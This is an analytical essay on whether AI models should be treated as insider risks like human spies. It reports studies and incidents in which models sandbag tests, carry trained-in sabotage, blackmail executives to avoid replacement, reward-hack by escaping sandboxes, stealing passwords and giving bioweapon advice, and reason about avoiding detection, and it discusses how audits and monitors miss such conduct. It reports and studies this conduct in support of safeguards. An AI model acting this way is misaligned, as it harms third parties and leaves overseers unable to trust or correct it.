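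Auditors did much worse in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), an experiment on models that deliberately do badly on tests of their abilities. The experiment used two such models and three harmless ones. The auditors classified one of the five correctly at first, and two once they could fine-tune the models. Tossing a coin for each model would have averaged 2.5 correct. The experiment shows that a capable team can fail, but one team and five models are too few to show how often auditors fail.

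### Misconduct that developers did not intend

Researchers deliberately made the sleeper agents, the hidden-objective model and the saboteurs misbehave. These cases are good evidence that a model can behave well in one setting and commit sabotage in another, but not that ordinary training would produce such a model. Reward hacking is a more natural way for one to arise. *Countdown-Code* (2026) argues that reward hacking can appear in an otherwise well-behaved model when training optimizes hard enough for an imperfect score.

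In August 2026, Anthropic researchers tried to estimate what would happen if a developer made little effort to prevent cheating during training (Qi, Wright and colleagues, *Training a misaligned reward seeker*). They trained a large Claude model on 80 real training environments they knew were open to cheating, to produce a model called Hacker-Opus. In simulations, Hacker-Opus broke out of the closed system it was supposed to work in, stole passwords and attacked other companies' computers to get an answer key. It also gave advice on making biological weapons when this would satisfy the program grading it. Before this training, the model had never carried out an unauthorised attack.

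Hacker-Opus seemed aligned when no grader was apparent and misconduct would earn no reward. The researchers found no sign that it tried to preserve itself or sabotage research, and they thought ordinary tests of its behaviour would have revealed little of the problem.

Claude Mythos 5 is a better example of ordinary training, because Anthropic did not try to make it misbehave. During a cybersecurity test, the model was supposed to attack only a simulated target, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. It uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software library, and 15 systems installed it. The model then used a password from one of those systems to enter a real security company's database. It kept writing that everything was simulated, despite strong evidence that it was not.

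Anthropic assessed this and three similar incidents and called the misconduct narrow in scope, because the models kept working on their assigned task and did not hide what they did. It thought such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. However, its simulations suggest that the recklessness was not limited to cybersecurity. In other kinds of programming work, Mythos 5 tried to get past the limits of its closed environment in 59% of runs. The earlier Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 70%, and the newer Mythos 5.1 in none.

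Anthropic could not trace the misconduct to a single cause. It had removed some training exercises that rewarded Mythos 5 for stopping when a task was impossible, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy. Staff also preferred the version without them. The company later called the removal a mistake, after a version trained with more of these exercises showed less of the biased reasoning that had helped Mythos 5 dismiss the evidence. Its audits before release had found no sign of misconduct this serious, and none had tested the model on an impossible task combined with mixed signals about what was real.

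Another possible domain is work that is hard to check. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from April 2026, an outside researcher writes that models seem to barely try on such tasks, especially conceptual writing. The researcher also found Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 much less aligned in practice than Anthropic's reports suggested. This is one user's impression, and a model that lacks the skill for a task can look like one that isn't trying.

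### When misconduct stays in one place

| Model | How it came to misbehave | Where it misbehaved | Where it seemed sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sleeper agents** | Researchers trained it to | When the year was 2024 | When the year was 2023 |
| **Saboteurs of Anthropic** | Researchers trained them to | Anthropic's work and some similar coding | Most other work |
| **GPT-4o with diluted insecure code** | Researchers trained it on bad code but not on the wider misconduct | Prompts that resembled code | Ordinary questions |
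| **Cheating model of November 2025** | Researchers encouraged cheating but not the wider misconduct | Agent tasks | Chat, after safety training |
| **Hacker-Opus** | Researchers left cheating possible on purpose | Tasks with a grader | Tasks without one |
| **Claude Mythos 5** | Ordinary training | Cybersecurity tests and some other coding | Ordinary use, in Anthropic's judgement |

Misconduct seems most likely to spread when all the training examples are bad and nothing in them distinguishes one situation from another. A model trained only on insecure code also misbehaved in conversations about medicine and history. Misconduct is more likely to stay within one context when training includes both good and bad conduct and some feature separates them, such as the topic of fish, a coding format or the presence of tools.

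Correcting a model can therefore confine its misbehavior to certain contexts. A developer who finds widespread misconduct and trains it away only in chat may turn a fault that any user would notice into one that appears only when the model works as an agent. The model may do less harm overall, but the remaining harm is harder to find.

A model's misconduct can also be limited to one kind of opportunity rather than one subject. Hacker-Opus misbehaved in areas as different as computer security and biology, but only where misconduct could earn a reward. Ames similarly sold whatever secrets each new post gave him. The cheating model of November 2025 sabotaged safety research, but Hacker-Opus apparently did not, so learning to cheat doesn't always lead to the same wider misconduct.

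The apparent purpose of the bad examples also affects how widely a model misbehaves. Training on insecure code written for a class caused almost no misconduct in ordinary conversation. But when Dubiński and colleagues phrased their questions to the trained GPT-4.1 as requests for teaching materials, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. The innocent explanation had narrowed the circumstances in which the bad examples had an effect, without removing the effect. Developers can test a model on prompts that resemble the bad examples, but if they don't know which ones were in the training data, they are unlikely to guess the right cue.

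## The case for and against treating a cooperative AI model as a potential insider

Testing may miss a hidden cue, so developers need safeguards that work even when it does. Organisations already have such safeguards for their staff, and several writers want to extend them to AI models. These writers recommend similar measures but make very different assumptions about the models.

### Who makes the comparison

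Martin and Mercer compared AI insiders with human ones in March 2025, before the best-known experiments, and described both by six main characteristics. The table applies these characteristics to Ana Montes and to the model that blackmailed an executive in Anthropic's first demonstration.

| | Ana Montes | Claude Sonnet 3.6 in the fictional company |
|---|---|---|
| **Intent** | Deliberate | Disputed, though it weighed its options in writing |
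| **Outside influence** | Cuban handlers, within limits she set | None |
| **Covertness** | Hidden for nearly 17 years | Open to its victim, who received the threat |
| **Timing** | Before she joined the DIA | After it learned of its replacement |
| **Access** | Secrets about Latin America | The company's email |
| **Competence** | High | Enough to connect the affair with the shutdown |

Martin and Mercer doubt that language models intend to deceive anyone. They discuss an experiment in which a model traded on an insider tip and hid its reasons from its manager. They think it was simply pursuing the goal of making money and did not see why the manager's disapproval mattered. They also thought that a model was unlikely to turn hostile solely because its owner was about to retire it, since models are not self-aware. Three months later, Claude Opus 4 usually blackmailed an executive in Anthropic's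 tests when the threat of replacement was its only motive. This went against their expectation, although researchers had contrived the situation.

In their June 2026 memorandum, Pistillo and colleagues define insider risk as authorised access combined with actions that can damage national security, whether or not the insider means to cause harm. They argue that AI models now have such access and can take such actions, so the risk from them is "functionally indistinguishable" from the human one. This is reasonable as a claim about harm, because a leaked file does the same damage whoever leaks it. But they end by applying the phrase to the models themselves, which does not follow, because two insiders can do the same harm and still need different checks. They do acknowledge that misconduct in a laboratory need not occur in real use.

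*The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial* (Graves, 2026) focuses mainly on intelligence agencies. The CIA's deputy director said in April 2026 that AI co-workers would help its analysts draft key judgements within a couple of years. Graves wants agencies to appoint counterintelligence officers for AI, who would track which data a model used, which reports it shaped and whether it behaved differently when the stakes were high. In her view, counterintelligence becomes relevant when a system has trusted access, some discretion and influence over what the agency believes, and when outsiders can't easily inspect how it works. She treats some other AI failures, such as invented answers, as problems of accuracy.

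Nadella (2026), Microsoft's chief executive, makes the argument that assumes the least about models. In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, he would treat them as insider risks "not because they are necessarily malicious", but because any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or come under someone else's control. Google DeepMind also treats its agents as potential insiders. Shah and Flynn compare its approach to that of a driving instructor with dual controls, who trusts the student but stays ready to brake.

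*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) makes the boldest version of the case, calling the analogy with human insiders "precise". According to the survey, the most dangerous human insiders have sincerely adopted a slightly wrong version of their organisation's goals, so they seem loyal, pass audits and do valuable work. None of the four spies fits this description, since Ames and Hanssen largely wanted money and Montes and Rocha served another government. The survey also concludes that no test before deployment can detect an AI insider of this kind, but only because it defines one as an agent that behaves correctly in every such test. The definition does not show that any such model exists. In Anthropic's audit, a human auditor with an automated assistant found all three models that had been deliberately trained as saboteurs.

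### Premise 1: good conduct alongside betrayal

Montes's top ratings are the best evidence that a person can behave well in most of a job and betray in one part of it. Those three saboteurs are the closest AI equivalent, although researchers trained them to behave that way.

Critics can fairly object that the most famous spies were not reliable employees. Ames slept at his desk and Hanssen was careless with secrets for most of his career, so neither shows that reliability is misleading. This weakens any argument that relies on those two, as Graves's partly does. It doesn't refute the premise that an insider can betray in one domain while performing reliably in others, since one good case is enough to show that this is possible. But it does count against the stronger claim that an excellent record is itself suspicious, because if betrayers break ordinary rules more often than their colleagues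 do, a good record is mild evidence of loyalty.

Another objection is that models have no reason to betray anyone, since they have no debts, missed promotions or country to spy for. Graves herself accepts that they do not act from money, ideology, coercion or ego. Yet in Anthropic's 2025 experiments, a conflicting goal or a threat led every model to blackmail or leak at least sometimes, and the misconduct almost vanished when both were absent. The goal and the threat affected the models much as debt affected Ames, whether or not the models felt anything. Some models also seem to have causes they favor, as Claude Mythos Preview's biased grading of transcripts suggests.

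The objection is right that human motives are a poor guide to a model's motives. A model's goals come from its training, its instructions and the material it reads, so financial checks cannot reveal them. However, an employer can often remove a dangerous motive by rewriting the instructions, which is much easier than paying off an employee's debts.

### Premise 2: what ordinary observation misses

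Montes did nothing visibly wrong at her desk, and even Google's million coding tasks may have included few real temptations.

But an employer can record far more of a model's work than of a person's. Nadella wants every meaningful action to leave evidence that people can read and nobody can alter. With a complete record, an employer no longer has to judge the model from a sample of its work, so that limit is less fixed for AI than for people. Somebody still has to examine the record, though. The FBI logged Hanssen's searches for years without looking at them. Companies with too many records for people to read will need other models to read them, and Nadella warns that this can produce "nested black boxes", with one opaque system monitoring another.

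Some betrayals would look normal even in a complete log. Kim Philby, an officer in MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, spied for the Soviet Union for decades. He headed MI6's anti-Soviet counterintelligence section and later became the agency's chief liaison with American intelligence in Washington. Graves considers him the sharpest analogy for AI because, besides stealing secrets, he worked where British and American officials decided what to believe about the Soviet Union, and he could see which suspicions were starting to form.

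An AI model that prepares an analyst's morning briefing would have some of the same influence, because it would choose which reports to include and which to treat as important before the analyst had read any of them. The briefing could mislead even if every sentence was accurate and the model had permission to open every file. Critics of Montes suspect she slanted her analysis of Cuba in much the same way.

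Graves blames Israel's intelligence failure before the 1973 Yom Kippur War on an assumption, not a traitor. Israeli intelligence had reports of Egyptian and Syrian preparations, but it assumed that Egypt would not attack until it had air superiority and that Syria would not attack alone. Honest analysts can therefore mislead an agency as badly as Philby could, so a misleading briefing is weak evidence that a model is disloyal. Whether or not the model is loyal, the agency needs someone to compare the briefing with the reports it left out.

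### Premise 3: rare but serious harm

Ames's June 1985 delivery and Claude Mythos 5's break-in at a real company both support the premise that the harm can occur in a rare part of the work.

One objection is that most AI failures are mistakes, so betrayal is the wrong thing to worry about. The best evidence for this comes from Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, who gave models the same tasks many times, usually at least 30. A model that keeps choosing the same wrong answer has a consistent error, or bias. A model that gives a different answer each time has an inconsistent one, or variance. The researchers add the two together:

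error = bias² + variance

They call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It runs from 0, when every error is consistent, to 1, when every error is inconsistent.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the open Qwen3 family on tasks including science questions, programming and AI safety questions. The longer a model reasoned, or the more actions it took, the more its errors came from variance. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions but not on the hardest. They concluded that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

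A critical reply, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objects that this technical meaning of incoherence is not the ordinary one. A short calculation supports the objection. If a model commits a harmful act with probability *p*, and the act is scored as 1 and its absence as 0, then the bias² is *p*², the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), and the total error is *p*. Dividing the variance by the total gives an error-incoherence of 1 − *p*. A model that blackmails someone in 10% of runs therefore counts as 90% incoherent, even if it plans the blackmail carefully every time, because the measure depends on how regularly the model acts and not on whether it acts with a purpose.

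Combining results from many tasks can also hide a betrayal. Suppose a model fails at random 2% of the time on each of 999 ordinary tasks and always betrays its employer on one other task. Its overall error-incoherence is about 93%, so its mistakes would look mostly random even though the betrayal is perfectly predictable.

Hägele and colleagues also limit their conclusion. They used tasks with clear targets and did not think that training had rewarded the wrong thing in them. Reward hacking is a case where training does reward the wrong thing, and they worry that in such cases consistent errors would come to dominate as models improve.

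Their study is still useful for choosing safeguards. When they averaged several answers from one OpenAI model, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, but the bias did not change. Averaging ten answers would therefore cut the random part of the error to a tenth but would not reduce error caused by a consistent aim. Limiting a model's access helps against both kinds of error, because a model cannot delete a database it cannot reach, whether by accident or on purpose. Nadella's case for safeguards therefore holds even if nearly all failures are mistakes.

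### Premise 4: the cost of safeguards

Audits exposed many of the frauds in CERT's files, including some by employees with good records. Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5 before release did not reveal how reckless it could be. Both are reasons to keep checking a model that has behaved well so far.

But suspicion can also do great harm. *A Fixation on Moles* (Royden, 2011) recounts how James Angleton, the CIA's counterintelligence chief, became convinced that the KGB had penetrated the agency at high levels. According to a Deseret News report on David Wise's book *Molehunt*, a 20-year search found no moles and damaged or destroyed the careers of more than 120 people. The newspaper reported that the officers who suffered later received compensation, but The Intercept's *How the CIA Writes History* (2016) mentions restitution only for some of those Angleton falsely accused.

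Less extreme measures can also backfire. In *Modeling the Influence of Positive Incentives on Insider Threat Risk Reduction*, Moore, who works at CERT, warns that relying too heavily on forcing employees to behave can make insider threats worse, and recommends also giving them reasons to want to act in the organisation's interests. *Reducing Insider Risk Through Positive Deterrence* suggests fair pay, flexible work and constructive supervision, which should reduce the resentment behind much sabotage, theft and espionage.

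It is doubtful that this advice applies to AI. A model has no career to ruin, and there is little reason to think flexible hours would make it more loyal. Strict warnings against cheating did increase other misconduct in Anthropic's training experiment, but the researchers did not attribute this to anything like an employee's resentment of harsh rules.

The burdens of distrusting a model fall mostly on people. Users have to wait for approvals, reviewers have to deal with false alarms, and employees may find their own messages to the model in the logs. For a model that only suggests headlines, heavy safeguards would probably cause more trouble than they prevented.

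An organization can also adopt safeguards without accusing anyone. A rule that two people must approve every large payment applies to honest and dishonest staff alike. In January 1986 the CIA restricted access to its new Soviet cases without naming a suspect. Angleton, by contrast, started out believing there was a traitor, and Brian Kelley's investigators treated even his passed polygraph as a sign of guilt. Their mistakes are a good argument against presuming guilt, but not against limiting access.

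### Which personnel practices carry over

Martin and Mercer found AI equivalents for most of the measures that employers use after hiring someone. Checks before hiring are harder to adapt, because a model has no criminal record or personal associates to investigate. Martin and Mercer suggest treating the developer's published description of a model as a sort of CV and examining the data used to train it. A body such as Britain's AI Security Institute could also keep records of misconduct by particular models.

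**Limited access** needs little adaptation for AI models. An organisation can give a model only the files and powers its task requires. Martin and Mercer warn about "privilege creep", in which employees keep their old permissions when they change roles, and a model could accumulate access in the same way. The main difficulty is that a model doing an engineer's work may need nearly as much access as an engineer.

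**Periodic rechecking** needs a different timetable for models. Employers recheck people because debts, divorces and new loyalties can change them over the years. A model may behave differently as soon as its developer updates it or someone rewrites its instructions, so it makes sense to recheck it after each important change. Martin and Mercer point out that an upgrade may get less scrutiny than the original version did. They also thought that evaluators with enough resources might be able to assess a model in a day, much faster than anyone could assess a person. But if the tests all share a weakness, running a thousand of them may reveal little more than running one.

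Reading the logs can catch an insider only if the insider does not control them the way Rita Crundwell controlled Dixon's accounts. Nadella applies the same principle to AI, saying that no single model should control both what a system does and the evidence people use to judge it.

**Reviewing past work** after a betrayal may take more effort when the insider is an AI model. Graves points out that a company can repair a model but cannot recall an intelligence report the model helped to write. The damage assessment for Montes concentrated on the secrets she might have given away. For an AI analyst, officials would also have to find out which judgements it had influenced and who had relied on them. They could do this only if the agency had kept track of the model's work from the start.

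An organisation can also pause a model, copy it and question the copies, which it cannot do with a person. Researchers can partly inspect the model's internal activity too. Graves describes an Anthropic method that translates some of this activity into ordinary language. When Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, the translation suggested that it was considering how to avoid detection. The translations are incomplete, but no security officer had even this much access to Hanssen's thoughts. Graves argues that an agency that chooses not to inspect a model will find that choice hard to defend if something goes wrong.

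Copying a model also creates a danger, because every copy shares the model's flaws. Suppose that each of 100 employees independently has a 1% chance of being a betrayer. There is about a 63% chance that at least one of them is, but almost no chance that they all are. Now suppose that 100 copies of one model do the work instead, and the model has a 1% chance of having a serious flaw. The expected number of bad workers is still one, but there is a 99% chance that no copy has the flaw and a 1% chance that all 100 do.

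This weakens any rule that requires two workers to approve a decision. The chance that two of the employees are both betrayers is 1 in 10,000, but for two copies of the model, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 100, so the second copy adds no protection against that flaw. Nadella and Martin and Mercer therefore recommend having different models check one another. This should help, but perhaps less than it seems. Hägele and colleagues cite evidence that models' errors become more alike as the models get larger.

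One advantage of a shared flaw is that finding it in one copy reveals it in all of them, and the developer may be able to correct them together. The CIA could not have made its other officers more honest by studying Ames. Shutting down only the copy that misbehaved, as an employer would dismiss one thief, would leave the flaw in the others.

### Three conclusions of different strength

The four premises support keeping safeguards despite good conduct, even if nobody thinks a particular model is probably disloyal. If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $50 million of damage, by betrayal or by mistake, a safeguard that halves that chance prevents an average loss of $25,000 a year. The safeguard is worth having if it costs less than that. A long clean record would change the answer only if it covered the part of the work where the damage could occur.

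The premises establish that a well-behaved model could betray its employer and that ordinary work might not reveal it, but they do not show that hidden disloyalty is likely. Showing that would require evidence about the particular model, such as a high rate of cheating in tests. Nadella writes that organisations must assume a model is compromised, but this is best read as a rule for designing systems rather than a claim that compromise is likely.

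**Treating the model as an enemy** goes much further than the premises allow. An enemy has a settled hostile aim, and no sensible organisation would let one manage its email. Anyone who believed this of the model might also repeat the mistake of Kelley's investigators, who counted good behaviour as proof of cunning. Under Bayes' rule, passing and failing a test can't both be evidence of guilt. If betrayers pass more often than loyal people do, they must fail less often, so an investigator who becomes more suspicious of a model when it passes would have to become less suspicious when it fails.
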